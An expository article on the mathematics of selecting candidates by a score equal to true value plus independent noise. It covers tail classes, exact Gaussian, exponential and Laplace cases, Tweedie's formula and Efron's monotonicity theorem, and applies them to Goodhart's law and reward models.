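# Selecting on true value plus noise: what extreme scores say about true value

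## The model: a score that is true value plus independent noise

Selection on a noisy score means choosing candidates by a measurement that mixes the quality one wants with error. Employers do this when they hire by interview, and investors do it when they pick funds by past returns. The top-scoring candidates are usually partly good and partly lucky. For many distributions, a stricter cut-off always raises the average true value of those selected. For others, that average levels off, or rises and then falls, and in the limit the highest scorers can be no better than candidates picked at random. The outcome depends on how quickly extreme true values and extreme errors become rare, which is described by the tails of their distributions.

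Take a research funder with 1,000 proposals and money for ten. A reviewer gives each proposal a single number, and the funder pays for the ten highest. The true value, V, is what the funder wants to be high, say the benefit that the project would bring (some authors call it the signal). The noise, X, is the reviewer's error. The funder sees only the score:

S = V + X.

Unless the text states otherwise, V and X are independent, so knowing a proposal's true value doesn't help predict the error in its score. The noise doesn't have to average zero, because a reviewer who scores every proposal two points too high doesn't change the ranking.

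Funding the ten highest-scoring proposals out of 1,000 means setting a threshold t that 1% of proposals reach. That share is the selection fraction, q = P(S ≥ t). Keeping only the best of n draws corresponds roughly to q = 1/n, because on average one in n draws reaches the threshold with that selection fraction.

The prior mean, E[V], is the expected true value of a candidate before selection. The exact-score mean, E[V | S = s], is the expected true value of a candidate who scores exactly s. The threshold mean, E[V | S ≥ t], is the expected true value of a candidate who scores t or more. It equals the average of the exact-score means from t upwards, weighted by how often each score occurs.

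Two dice show the difference between the exact-score mean and the threshold mean. Let the true value V be the roll of one die and the noise X the roll of another, so the prior mean of V is 3.5. A total of exactly 11 requires a 5 and a 6, in either order, so the exact-score mean at 11 is 5.5. A total of at least 11 also includes the double six, which raises the threshold mean to 17/3, or about 5.67. The selection fraction for this threshold is 3/36.

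El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same model in different notation. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.) If ε² is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of V, the correlation between V and S is 1/√(1 + ε²). Noise with a quarter of the variance of V therefore gives a correlation of 0.89. This correlation is a limited summary of a score's quality because it depends only on the variances. Gaussian noise and power-law noise of equal variance give the same correlation, but they can lead to opposite results under extreme selection. A funder who has checked that scores correlate well with outcomes across all proposals has therefore learned rather little about the top ten.

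### How heavy is a tail?

The tail function of X is the probability that X exceeds t, as a function of t. (For continuous distributions it makes no difference whether one writes "exceeds" or "reaches".) The useful thing to know about it is how hard it is to go a little further: given that the noise has already reached t, what is the chance that it reaches t + c? That chance is the ratio

P(X ≥ t + c) / P(X ≥ t).

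The table gives the ratio for c = 1 in five distributions, at a moderate t and at a very large one.

| Distribution of X | Tail function | Ratio at t = 4 | Ratio at t = 100 | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | roughly e^(−t²/2) / (2.5t) | 0.009 | about 2 × 10^(−44) | 0 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | e^(−t) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Stretched exponential | e^(−√t) | 0.79 | 0.95 | 1 |
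| Lognormal (ln X is standard Gaussian) | Gaussian tail function at ln t | 0.65 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Power law | t^(−2) | 0.64 | 0.98 | 1 |

A tail is **lighter than exponential** if the ratio goes to 0 for every c above 0. The Gaussian is the standard example. As a Gaussian variable passes higher thresholds, the probability that it exceeds the threshold by at least one more unit falls toward 0.

For an **exponential** tail with rate λ, the ratio is e^(−λc) at every t. The distribution is memoryless, so noise above 100 is exactly as likely to exceed 101 as noise above 4 is to exceed 5. For gamma, logistic and Laplace distributions (the Laplace is an exponential on both sides of zero), the ratio approaches a constant between 0 and 1 as t grows.

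Noise is **long-tailed** if, for every fixed c, the ratio P(noise > t + c) / P(noise > t) goes to 1 as t grows. Noise that exceeds a very large t will therefore almost certainly exceed t + c as well.

**Subexponential** distributions form a slightly narrower class. A positive random variable X is subexponential if P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows, where X₁ and X₂ are independent copies of X. The probability that the larger copy exceeds x is also close to 2P(X > x) for large x, so when the sum exceeds a large x, one of the copies almost always exceeds x by itself. The lognormal and the stretched exponential are both subexponential. For noise that can be negative, *Two-node queueing network with a heavy-tailed random input* (2013) applies the same test to the larger of X and 0.

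A **power law** has a tail function proportional to t^(−a), at least for large t. In that range, doubling t always multiplies the tail function by 2^(−a). The Pareto distribution is the simplest example. Student's t-distribution and the Cauchy distribution behave the same way at large values.

These heavier classes are nested, according to *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013): power-law tails are subexponential, subexponential tails are long-tailed, and long-tailed distributions are heavy-tailed, meaning that E[e^(cX)] is infinite for every c above 0. The converses are false, but the gap between long-tailed and subexponential is narrow. *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018) gives a simple heavy-tailed function that is not long-tailed, but describes examples of long-tailed distributions that are not subexponential as more involved. Someone fitting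 distributions to data is unlikely to encounter such an example, so the distinction matters mainly because some proofs require subexponential tails.

In the family of distributions whose tail function behaves like e^(−λt^τ), the tail is heavier than exponential when τ is below 1, exponential when τ = 1, and lighter than exponential when τ is above 1 (Bladt and Yslas, 2021, *Heavy-tailed phase-type distributions*). The stretched exponential in the table has τ = 1/2, and the Gaussian corresponds to τ = 2.

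The hazard rate, which is the density at t divided by the probability of exceeding t, also shows this division. For the standard Gaussian it is close to t and grows without bound, for the exponential it is constant, and for a power law it is a/t, which shrinks to zero. *Tail asymptotics of light-tailed Weibull-like sums* (2017) sorts a large family of distributions by the limit of the reciprocal of the hazard rate.

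A density is log-concave if its logarithm is a concave function, as with the Gaussian, logistic, exponential and Laplace. This condition applies to the whole density, including its middle. A log-concave density never has a tail heavier than exponential. A power-law density is not log-concave, because its logarithm, −(a + 1) ln t plus a constant, is convex.

Some of these terms are easy to misread. "Light-tailed" usually means only "not heavy-tailed", so it covers the exponential as well as the Gaussian, whereas "lighter than exponential" excludes the exponential. In work on concentration inequalities, "subexponential" describes a tail no heavier than an exponential one, which is nearly the reverse of its meaning here. Some distributions fit none of the classes because the ratio has no limit. For example, if X is the number of heads before the first tail in a run of fair coin tosses, X takes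 only whole values, so with c = 1/2 the ratio keeps jumping between 1/2 and 1 as t grows.

### The tail index

The tail probability P(V ≥ t) is proportional to t^(−a), where a is the tail index. Differentiating gives a density proportional to t^(−(a+1)). A smaller index means a heavier tail. The mean is finite only if a is above 1, and the variance only if a is above 2.

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) also defines the index by the tail function, following a textbook by Resnick. It lists the lognormal as an example, but the lognormal does not fit, because its tail function eventually falls faster than any power of t. El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead use the density exponent, which is larger by one. They require an exponent above 3 so that the noise has finite variance, which is the same as requiring a to be above 2. Their worked case, with density exponents of 7 for the goal and 3.5 for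 the discrepancy, has tail indices of 6 and 2.5. The difference between the goal's exponent and the discrepancy's is the same under either convention, but cut-offs shift by one, so a reader who doesn't notice the change of convention will misplace the boundary at which the mean or the variance becomes infinite.

### What independence guarantees

If true value and noise are independent, the threshold mean is never below the prior mean, however heavy or light their tails are, provided that V has a finite mean and some candidates reach the threshold. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa set the proof as an exercise in their AI alignment blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) and gave the answer in a follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023).

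Start with selection on V itself. For any cut-off u that V can reach, the prior mean is a weighted average of two numbers, the mean of V among values of at least u and the mean of V among values below u. Every value in the upper group is larger than every value in the lower group. Discarding the lower group therefore cannot reduce the average, and

E[V | V ≥ u] ≥ E[V].

Given that the noise X equals x, V keeps its original distribution because V and X are independent. The score reaches t exactly when V is at least t − x, so the expected true value of the selected candidates with this much noise is E[V | V ≥ t − x]. This is at least E[V] by the inequality above with u = t − x.

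The last step is to average E[V | V ≥ t − x] over x, weighting each noise value by how often it occurs among the selected candidates. High noise is more common among them than in the original distribution of X. The resulting threshold mean is at least E[V] whatever the weights, because every number being averaged is at least E[V]. Its exact value does depend on the weights. With the dice and a threshold of 11, noise of 6 requires V ≥ 5 and gives a mean V of 5.5, while noise of 5 requires V = 6. Two of the three selected outcomes have noise of 6, so the threshold mean is (2 × 5.5 + 6)/3 = 17/3, as before.

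The guarantee does not apply to the exact-score mean, which can fall below the prior mean. Suppose that V is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that X is 0 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise. A candidate who scores exactly 10 is in the top tenth but certainly has a true value of 0, below the prior mean of 0.5. The guarantee also does not make strict selection better than mild selection. In the same example, raising the threshold from 1 to 10 lowers the threshold mean from 0.91 to 0.5, and raising it to 11 then increases the mean to 1. Independence ensures only that selecting above a threshold does no worse on average than choosing at random, leaving aside the resources spent on scoring the candidates. Thomas and Kwa call a return to the prior mean "catastrophic", which is a strong word for a result equal to the average from random selection.

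Unbiased noise is not enough without independence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which V is never positive and −V has an exponential distribution. The noise has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but its power-law tail is heavier where V is lower. As the threshold rises, the candidates above it are increasingly the worst ones, and the threshold mean falls without limit. The funder could face a similar dependence, because its most unusual proposals may be both the most likely to do harm and the hardest to judge. Thomas and Kwa expect independence to fail in the application that interested them, rating plans for alignment research, because more complicated plans probably vary more in value and are also harder to evaluate.

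### Where the question came from

The oldest related problem is regression to the mean. Francis Galton reported in 1885 that the children of very tall or very short parents tend to be closer to average height than their parents are. In this pattern, an extreme measurement reliably predicts a less extreme value, but there is no suggestion that the predicted value could fall as the measurement rises.

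Bayesian statisticians met that possibility when they studied outliers. If S is one observation of an unknown quantity V, made with error X, then the exact-score mean is the posterior mean, the best estimate of V after seeing the data. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling*, trace the idea to de Finetti in 1961 and Lindley in 1968, who saw that heavy-tailed distributions make such estimates more robust to outliers. In 1973, Dawid established conditions under which the estimate ends up ignoring the outlier completely. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review the fifty years of work that followed. Statisticians in this tradition want the estimate to ignore a wild observation, but when it does, choosing candidates for their extreme scores can fail to find those with high true value.

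Management researchers have studied this problem in their work on luck. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) begins its account with James March, whose 1977 work treated the careers of school superintendents as nearly random. In his 1991 model, winning a crowded contest depends more on high variance than on a high average. Denrell and Liu (2012) went further, with a model in which the top performers have lower expected merit than the tier below them. Their model includes a rich-get-richer mechanism, so performance is not simply merit plus independent noise.

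The version with a threshold and a limit came out of discussions of Goodhart's law. Before the proof was finished, Kwa asked publicly whether the result was already standard in statistics, since a textbook he had looked through did not quite contain it. One reply mentioned work on reward models (learned scoring functions that developers use to train language models). The researchers had noticed the effect but had proved only that true value keeps rising when the noise is definitely not heavy-tailed. Thomas and Kwa published two posts in May 2023, with theorems for noise lighter than exponential and for subexponential noise. They used lemmas from *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions* by Foss, Korshunov and Zachary, and reported that they had not seen the results elsewhere. *Catastrophic Goodhart* by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) is a later, peer-reviewed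 version.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's paper is dated October 2024, but that doesn't reliably show who found the result first. According to a footnote, the paper had stalled while one of them worked at Google, because of a passage that mentioned YouTube. The answer to Kwa's question is probably "in part". Dawid's 1973 conditions concern a single exact observation, which is close to the exact-score mean. The threshold mean averages over all scores above a cut-off and needs a separate argument.

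## Cases that can be solved exactly: Gaussian, exponential and Laplace

For a few pairs of distributions, the expected true value at a given score has a simple formula. The method is the same each time. A score of s can come from any split in which V = v and X = s − v. Since V and X are independent, the density of V given S = s is proportional to

f_V(v) · f_X(s − v),

where f_V and f_X are the densities of true value and noise. The exact-score mean is the average of v under these weights.

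If V and X have the same distribution, swapping them changes nothing, so each accounts for half of the score on average and the exact-score mean is s/2. This holds whatever the tails, as long as the mean is finite, but the typical split between V and X depends heavily on the tails. When both are standard Gaussians and the score is 8, the split 4 + 4 is e^16, or about nine million, times as likely as 8 + 0. When both are exponential with the same rate, all splits are equally likely. With still heavier tails, lopsided splits are more likely than even ones, and a high score usually means a large V or a large X but not both. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* places the change from even to lopsided splits at exponential tails.

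### Gaussian true value, Gaussian noise

Let V and X be Gaussian with mean 0 and variances σ_V² and σ_X². The weights are

exp(−v²/(2σ_V²) − (s − v)²/(2σ_X²)).

The exponent is quadratic in v. Completing the square turns it into −½(1/σ_V² + 1/σ_X²)(v − ks)² plus terms that don't involve v, where k = σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²). Given the score, V is therefore Gaussian with mean ks:

E[V | S = s] = s · σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²).

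If the prior mean is μ instead of 0, the formula becomes μ + k(s − μ). Each extra point of score adds k to the expected true value, whether the score is 1 or 100.

The threshold mean is k times the average score of the selected candidates. For a Gaussian score with standard deviation σ_S, the top fraction q averages σ_S · φ(z)/q, where φ is the standard Gaussian density and z is the threshold in standard deviations. For the top 1%, z is 2.33 and φ(z)/q is 2.67. A funder who could select on V itself, with variance 1, would get a mean of 2.67. If the noise also has variance 1, the score has a standard deviation of 1.41 and the selected scores average 3.77. Here k is 1/2, so the mean true value is 1.88.

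The ratio of 1.88 to 2.67 is 0.71, which is the correlation between V and S, and is the same at every selection fraction. So for a Gaussian pair, though not in general, the funder can use the overall correlation to predict what extreme selection will yield. To make up the loss and reach a mean true value of 2.67 when selecting by score, the funder would have to keep about one proposal in 4,700 instead of one in 100.

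In the Gaussian case, the points on a scatter plot of true value against score form a tilted ellipse. The average V rises more slowly than the ellipse's long axis, which *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes as easy to mistake for the average. With equal variances, the average rises by 0.5 per point of score and the axis by 0.62. The average still keeps rising, and the post calls the Gaussian proxy inefficient but not doomed.

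In a well-known baseball example, Roberto Clemente hit .400 in his first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season, the best start in a sample of 18 players whose average was .265. The Gaussian formula pulls every player about four-fifths of the way back to the group average. It predicted .290 for Clemente, but he hit .346 over the rest of the season. Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, treat this underestimate as a defect of the Gaussian assumption, because the formula does not allow for the possibility that an exceptional start reflects exceptional skill.

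One player is weak evidence for that. Chance alone gives Clemente's average over his remaining 367 at-bats a standard deviation of about .024, so he finished a little over two standard deviations above the prediction, and he is famous in this literature because the prediction was wrong. The four players with the highest early averages in the same table provide a fairer test of selection. They averaged .367 at first, and the same shrinkage towards the group average predicts about .284 for them. They went on to average .286.

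### Why the correlation vanishes while the mean rises

Among the selected candidates, the correlation between V and S falls towards zero as the threshold rises. In the Gaussian case, this happens because the selected scores span a narrower range, not because the score has failed.

For Gaussian variables, V = kS + W, where the remainder W is independent of S, so selection on S leaves W's variance at kσ_X². Gaussian tails thin out so quickly that most candidates who pass a high threshold t pass it narrowly, and the variance of their scores shrinks roughly like σ_S⁴/t². As t rises, the group's average true value rises by k for every extra point in its average score, but differences in score explain less and less of the variation in true value within the group. The scores therefore become less useful for identifying the best of the selected candidates.

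Theorem 2 of El-Mhamdi and Hoang gives the rate. Let ε² again be the noise variance divided by the variance of V. As the selection fraction q goes to 0, the correlation within the selected group behaves like

1 / (ε · √(2 ln(1/q) − ln ln(1/q²) − ln 2π)).

The square root approximates z, so the correlation is close to 1/(εz). The correlation declines very slowly as q shrinks, because z grows very slowly. With equal variances, the exact correlation is 0.71 among all candidates, 0.38 in the top tenth, 0.30 in the top 1% and 0.19 in the top millionth. The theorem's approximation is poor at ordinary selection fractions (0.44 instead of 0.30 for the top 1%) and decent at one in a million (0.21 instead of 0.19).

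El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that there is little to worry about while q stays above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)). For ε = 1/4 that is about one candidate in 3,000, where the correlation has fallen from 0.97 to about 0.7. The rule is a rough guide to when the ranking within the group becomes unreliable. For independent Gaussians, stricter selection keeps raising the expected true value even past this threshold.

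In the proof, the covariance between V and X within the selected group tends to −σ_V²σ_X²/(σ_V² + σ_X²) for general variances σ_V² and σ_X². V and X are independent in the population, but they become strongly dependent in the selected group because every selected candidate has nearly the same total, so those with more true value have less noise.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this combination of a vanishing correlation and a rising mean "benign". They also let V and X covary. With covariance c, the threshold mean grows like

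t · (σ_V² + c)/(σ_V² + σ_X² + 2c).

The result is stated under the condition that V has a larger variance than the noise. When c = 0, this condition is unnecessary because the fraction is positive for any variances. In general, the fraction is positive only if σ_V² + c is positive. Even with Gaussian tails, then, raising the threshold can lower the mean true value when the noise has a larger variance than V and is strongly negatively correlated with it. For example, if σ_V² = 1, σ_X² = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, and each extra point on the threshold eventually lowers the mean true value by a quarter of a point.

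### Exponential true value, exponential noise

Now let V and X be exponential with rates λ_V and λ_X, so that a higher rate means a faster-falling tail and a smaller mean, 1/λ. Both are positive, so a score of s requires V to lie between 0 and s. The weights are

exp(−λ_V v − λ_X(s − v)), which is proportional to exp((λ_X − λ_V)v).

The outcome depends on the sign of λ_X − λ_V.

If the rates are equal, the weights are constant. V is uniform between 0 and s, and its mean is s/2.

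If the true value has the heavier tail (λ_V < λ_X), the weights increase with v and concentrate near s. As s grows, the mean true value given a score of exactly s approaches s − 1/(λ_X − λ_V). The expected noise therefore levels off at 1/(λ_X − λ_V), and further increases in the score come almost entirely from true value.

If the noise has the heavier tail (λ_V > λ_X), the weights decrease with v, like an exponential density with rate λ_V − λ_X cut off at s. Raising s only moves the cut-off further out, so the exact-score mean levels off at 1/(λ_V − λ_X), which is always above the prior mean of 1/λ_V.

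Take λ_V = 2 and λ_X = 1. The prior mean is 0.5 and the exact-score mean is 1 − s/(e^s − 1). This equals 0.42 at a score of 1 (where V cannot exceed 1), 0.69 at 2, 0.97 at 5 and 0.9995 at 10. On average, a candidate who scores 10 has about one point of true value and nine of noise, and one who scores 100 has about one and 99. The threshold mean converges to the same limit. It is 0.70 for the top half, 0.91 for the top tenth and 0.99 for the top 1%, whereas selecting the top 1% on V itself would give 2.80. The funder can nearly double the prior mean by selecting on score, but selecting the top tenth already achieves most of that gain.

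The three outcomes differ sharply in the limit, but when the rates are nearly equal, the exact-score mean stays close to s/2 over a wide range of scores. With λ_V = 1.01 and λ_X = 1, its limit is 100. At a score of 20, which about one candidate in 20 million reaches, the mean is about 9.7, just below s/2, and the eventual flattening of the curve is not detectable from scores in that range.

### Exponential noise with any true value

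The flattening doesn't depend on V being exponential. Suppose X is exponential with rate λ_X and V has any distribution with a finite mean. A candidate with true value v passes the threshold t with probability e^(−λ_X(t − v)) if v is below t, and with certainty otherwise. If two candidates' true values are below t and differ by c, the better one is e^(λ_X c) times as likely to pass, whatever the value of t. Raising the threshold reduces both chances by the same factor, so it reduces the number selected without changing the mix of true values.

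In the limit, selection reweights the distribution of V by exp(λ_X v), and the threshold mean tends to

E[V · e^(λ_X V)] / E[e^(λ_X V)].

If both averages are finite, the mean levels off at this ratio. If either is infinite, large true values keep contributing however high the threshold is, and the mean grows without limit. The exponential pair fits this rule. With λ_V = 2 and λ_X = 1, reweighting e^(−2v) by e^v gives e^(−v), an exponential density with mean 1, so the mean levels off at 1. With equal rates, E[e^(λ_X V)] is infinite, so the mean keeps growing.

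The same reasoning explains why exponential noise is the boundary case. An extra unit of true value lowers the noise a candidate needs to pass from t + 1 to t, which multiplies its chance of passing by P(X ≥ t) / P(X ≥ t + 1). For exponential noise, this factor is the same at every threshold. For Gaussian noise, it grows without bound as the threshold rises, so stricter thresholds increasingly favour candidates with high true value. For power-law noise, it falls towards 1, so very strict thresholds hardly favour them at all.

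Theorem 1 of El-Mhamdi and Hoang is an instance of the reweighting rule. They let V be uniform between 0 and 1 and the noise exponential with rate λ. Once t reaches 1, no candidate can pass on true value alone, so the weights e^(λv) apply to everyone exactly and not just in the limit. The mean of v between 0 and 1 under those weights is

(λe^λ − e^λ + 1) / (λ(e^λ − 1)),

which is their formula. The threshold mean stays at this value for every threshold of 1 or more, that is, for every selection fraction up to (1 − e^(−λ))/λ. The correlation within the selected group is exactly zero from that point on, because the noise is memoryless: whatever a selected candidate's true value, its score exceeds the threshold by 1/λ on average.

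The paper's conversion from λ to the noise-to-signal ratio ε appears to contain an error. It sets λ = 1/(ε√12), but a uniform variable on [0, 1] has a standard deviation of 1/√12, so noise with ε times that standard deviation requires λ = √12/ε. Correcting this keeps the form of the theorem but changes its numbers a lot. For ε = 0.1, the plateau rises from 0.71 to 0.97, and it starts at the top 3% of candidates instead of the top 33%. With the corrected conversion, even noise as variable as the true value (ε = 1) gives a plateau of 0.74, about halfway between the prior mean of 0.5 and the maximum of 1.

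### Mixing Gaussian and Laplace

The Laplace distribution with scale b has density proportional to e^(−|v|/b) and variance 2b². Give V this distribution and let the noise be Gaussian with variance σ_X². For positive v the weights are

exp(−v/b − (s − v)²/(2σ_X²)),

and completing the square gives a Gaussian centred at s − σ_X²/b. For negative v the centre is s + σ_X²/b, but only the part of that curve below zero counts, and at high scores it is negligible. At high scores, then,

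E[V | S = s] ≈ s − σ_X²/b.

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the full distribution in this case, a mixture of two truncated Gaussians centred at the observation plus and minus a constant. This formula subtracts a fixed amount from the score, whereas the Gaussian formula subtracts a fixed share of it. Pericchi and Perez propose it as one remedy for the Clemente problem, and link it to the "limited translation" estimators that Efron and Morris had built by hand for the same purpose. They report that 80% prediction intervals from their heavier-tailed models include Clemente's final average, while those from the Gaussian model do not.

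When V is instead Gaussian and the noise X is Laplace with scale b, the noise accounts on average for about s − σ_V²/b of a high score s, so the average true value stays near σ_V²/b however high the score is. The reweighting rule gives the same value, because the right tail of Laplace noise is exponential with rate 1/b, and multiplying a Gaussian density with mean 0 by e^(v/b) shifts its mean to σ_V²/b.

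The table compares three pairs in which V and X each have mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between V and S is 0.71 in all of them.

| Selection fraction | Gaussian V, Gaussian noise | Laplace V, Gaussian noise | Gaussian V, Laplace noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.24 | 1.31 | 1.20 |
| 1% | 1.88 | 2.77 | 1.40 |
| 0.01% | 2.80 | 6.02 | 1.41 |
| 0.0001% | 3.50 | 9.28 | 1.41 |

A funder who keeps the top 10% would have trouble telling these cases apart. At the top 1%, the threshold mean in one case is twice that in another, and beyond that, stricter selection does not raise the threshold mean in the last column.

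### Tweedie's formula

When the noise is Gaussian, the exact-score mean can be read from the distribution of scores alone:

E[V | S = s] = s + σ_X² · (d/ds) ln f_S(s),

where f_S is the density of the score. The proof takes one differentiation. The density f_S(s) is the average, over all true values v, of the Gaussian noise density at s − v. Differentiating that noise density with respect to s multiplies it by −(s − v)/σ_X². Averaging over v gives f_S′(s) = −f_S(s) · (s − E[V | S = s])/σ_X², and rearranging gives the formula.

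The formula confirms the result for a Laplace true value. At high scores f_S falls like e^(−s/b), the same rate as the Laplace tail, because Gaussian noise has too light a tail to change that rate. The logarithm of f_S therefore has slope −1/b, and the formula gives s − σ_X²/b.

The identity is named after Maurice Tweedie, whom Robbins credited when he published it in 1956. According to *Tweedie Calculus* (Torres, 2026), it was already in print by 1926, in a paper by Dyson that attributed it to the astronomer Arthur Eddington.

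Tweedie's formula depends on the distribution of V only through f_S, as *Tweedie's Formula and Score-Driven Updating* (2026) points out, and f_S can be estimated from a histogram of scores. Our funder could therefore correct the top scores without knowing how true quality is distributed, provided that the review errors are Gaussian with a known variance. Geneticists make a similar correction when they rank very large numbers of genetic variants by estimated effect, because the top estimates are too high for the same reason that the top proposals are overrated. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes a method that fits a smooth curve to all the estimates and applies Tweedie's formula to each one.

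The slope of ln f_S is hard to estimate at the very top, where there are few scores. A common approach fits a polynomial to ln f_S. Datta and Polson (2025), in *Polynomial Log-Marginals and Tweedie's Formula*, prove that no distribution of true value can make ln f_S a polynomial of degree three or more, and that ln f_S is quadratic only if V is Gaussian. A fitted cubic may still work well in the middle of the range, but at extreme scores its highest power dominates, and the correction then depends more on the choice of curve than on the data. The theorem also means that, under Gaussian noise, the straight-line rule E[V | S = s] = ks holds only for Gaussian true values.

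Torres derives less convenient counterparts for many other kinds of noise. For Laplace noise, the correction at s requires an integral over the whole score density, not just its slope at s.

A mirror image of Tweedie's formula holds when V is Gaussian, with mean m, and the noise is arbitrary. Datta and Polson give it in a more general form and credit it to earlier work by Polson:

E[V | S = s] = m − σ_V² · (d/ds) ln f_S(s).

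Multiplying by f_S(s), integrating from t upwards and dividing by P(S ≥ t) turns this into a statement about the threshold mean:

E[V | S ≥ t] = m + σ_V² · f_S(t)/P(S ≥ t).

The last factor is the hazard rate of the score, so for a Gaussian true value the gain from selection at threshold t is exactly σ_V² times that hazard rate. With Gaussian noise, the hazard rate grows roughly in proportion to t, and so does the gain. With Laplace noise, the hazard rate approaches 1/b, so the gain approaches its plateau of σ_V²/b. With power-law noise of tail index a, the hazard rate is approximately a/t at high thresholds, so the threshold mean falls back toward m.

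## When a higher score always means higher expected value

With power-law noise, a candidate who scores 100 can have a lower expected true value than one who scores 5. With Gaussian, exponential or Laplace noise, a higher score never means a lower expected true value, whatever the distribution of true value. All three noise distributions have log-concave densities, and the statistician Bradley Efron proved the central theorem about such densities and sums in 1965.

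### Efron's theorem

Let V and X be independent, each with a log-concave density, and let Φ(V, X) be any quantity that never falls when V or X rises. Then

E[Φ(V, X) | V + X = s] is nondecreasing in s.

Choosing Φ = V gives the exact-score mean, and Φ = X gives the expected noise. If Φ is 1 when V clears some bar and 0 otherwise, its mean is the chance that a proposal is good enough to fund, so that chance never falls as the score rises. A version for whole numbers covers dice. If Φ is the smaller of two dice, its average is 1 for a total of 3, 2 for a total of 7 and 5 for a total of 11, and it never falls as the total rises from 3 to 11.

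To prove the theorem, compare two scores, s and a higher one s′. The density of V given a score of s is proportional to f_V(v) · f_X(s − v). Dividing the density for s′ by the density for s cancels f_V and leaves, up to a constant,

f_X(s′ − v) / f_X(s − v).

The logarithm of this ratio is the change in ln f_X from s − v to s′ − v, an interval of fixed length. Raising v moves the interval to the left, where ln f_X rises more or falls less because it is concave. The ratio is therefore nondecreasing in v. Statisticians call this property a monotone likelihood ratio.

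Moving from s to s′ therefore reweights the distribution of V by some nondecreasing weight w(V) with mean 1. For any nondecreasing function F, this changes the mean of F(V) by the covariance of F(V) and w(V) at score s. To see that this covariance cannot be negative, let V₁ and V₂ be independent draws of V given s. The product (F(V₁) − F(V₂)) · (w(V₁) − w(V₂)) is never negative, because its factors never have opposite signs, and its average is twice the covariance. Letting F(V) be 1 when V exceeds v and 0 otherwise shows that P(V > v | S = s) never falls as s rises, so no quantile of V falls either.

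So far the proof has used only the log-concavity of the noise. Exchanging V and X gives the same result for the quantiles of X, this time from the log-concavity of V.

The remaining step combines the two. Let v_u(s) be the u-quantile of V given the score, the value that V stays below with probability u. When V = v_u(s), the noise is s − v_u(s), which is the (1 − u)-quantile of X given the score. Both are nondecreasing in s, so Φ(v_u(s), s − v_u(s)) is too. Averaging over all u between 0 and 1 gives the theorem. Saumard and Wellner (2017) use this argument in *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on R^2*, but their printed formula pairs the u-quantile of one variable with the u-quantile of the other. The second should be the (1 − u)-quantile, because a high V goes with a low X when the total is fixed, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. For densities that are zero in places, they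 add a little Gaussian noise to both variables and let its variance shrink to zero.

When both densities are log-concave, a one-point increase in score never lowers the expected value of V or X, and the changes in the two expected values add up to one point. So the slope of the exact-score mean of V always lies between 0 and 1.

The theorem extends to any number of independent log-concave variables, because a sum of such variables is itself log-concave. *A queueing theoretical proof of increasing property of Polya frequency functions* (Daduna and Szekli, 1996) gives an elementary proof for non-negative variables. The theorem therefore still applies when a funder adds up five reviewers' scores, provided the reviewers' errors are independent and log-concave. Efron also showed that the mean of Φ among candidates who score between a and a + b never falls when a or b rises.

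### What each assumption contributes

Because f_V cancelled in the likelihood ratio, log-concave noise is enough to make the exact-score mean nondecreasing for every distribution of V, including those with a power-law tail, several separate peaks or only two possible values. Someone who knows that the errors are log-concave can therefore be sure that a higher score never means a lower expected value, without knowing how true value is distributed among the candidates.

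A formula for the slope shows the mechanism. Saumard and Wellner (2014), in *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity*, differentiate the conditional mean directly. Writing g_X = −ln f_X, their result is

(d/ds) E[V | S = s] = −Cov(V, g_X′(X) | S = s).

Among candidates with the same score, those with more true value have less noise. If the noise is log-concave, g_X′ is nondecreasing, so g_X′(X) never increases as V increases. The covariance is then zero or negative, and the slope is zero or positive.

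For Gaussian noise, g_X′(x) is x/σ_X² when the noise has mean 0, and the slope becomes

Var(V | S = s) / σ_X².

The mean true value at an exact score rises fastest where true value is most uncertain given the score. If V is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the noise is a standard Gaussian, the slope reaches its maximum of 0.25 at a score of 0.5, where both values are equally likely. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) proves the Gaussian case by the same covariance argument, for any distribution of V and any increasing function of V.

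Log-concavity of V makes the expected noise rise with the score as well. Without it, the expected noise can fall, as it does at high scores when V follows a power law and the noise is Gaussian. By Tweedie's formula, the expected noise at a high score s is then about σ_X²(a + 1)/s, where a is the tail index of V. With a = 3 and noise of variance 1, it is about 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.04 at a score of 100. The exact-score mean therefore rises by slightly more than one point per point of score. Falling noise is no problem for someone selecting for true value, so selection doesn't need the assumption that V is log-concave.

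The theorem can also apply to heavy-tailed quantities if they are multiplied rather than added. *A constraint on the dynamics of wealth concentration* (2022) takes this approach to wealth, writing the logarithm of a random variable as the sum of two independent terms with log-concave densities. If a reviewer's score is true value times an error, and both are lognormal, their logarithms are Gaussian and the theorem applies to them. True value is an increasing function of its own logarithm, so its mean also rises with the score. If the same lognormal error were added to the true value, the noise would be long-tailed and the theorem would not apply. It therefore makes sense to check whether an error adds to the true value or multiplies it before considering the error's tail.

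Hwang and Stefanski used Efron's theorem in 1994 to study regressions with a variable measured with error, as Saumard and Wellner recount. Suppose that a project's later success depends on its score only through its true value, that average success rises with true value, and that the noise is independent and log-concave. Then average success must also rise with the score. The funder can check this against its own records. If average success dips as scores rise, by more than chance would explain, at least one of these assumptions is wrong.

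### Why the noise has to be log-concave

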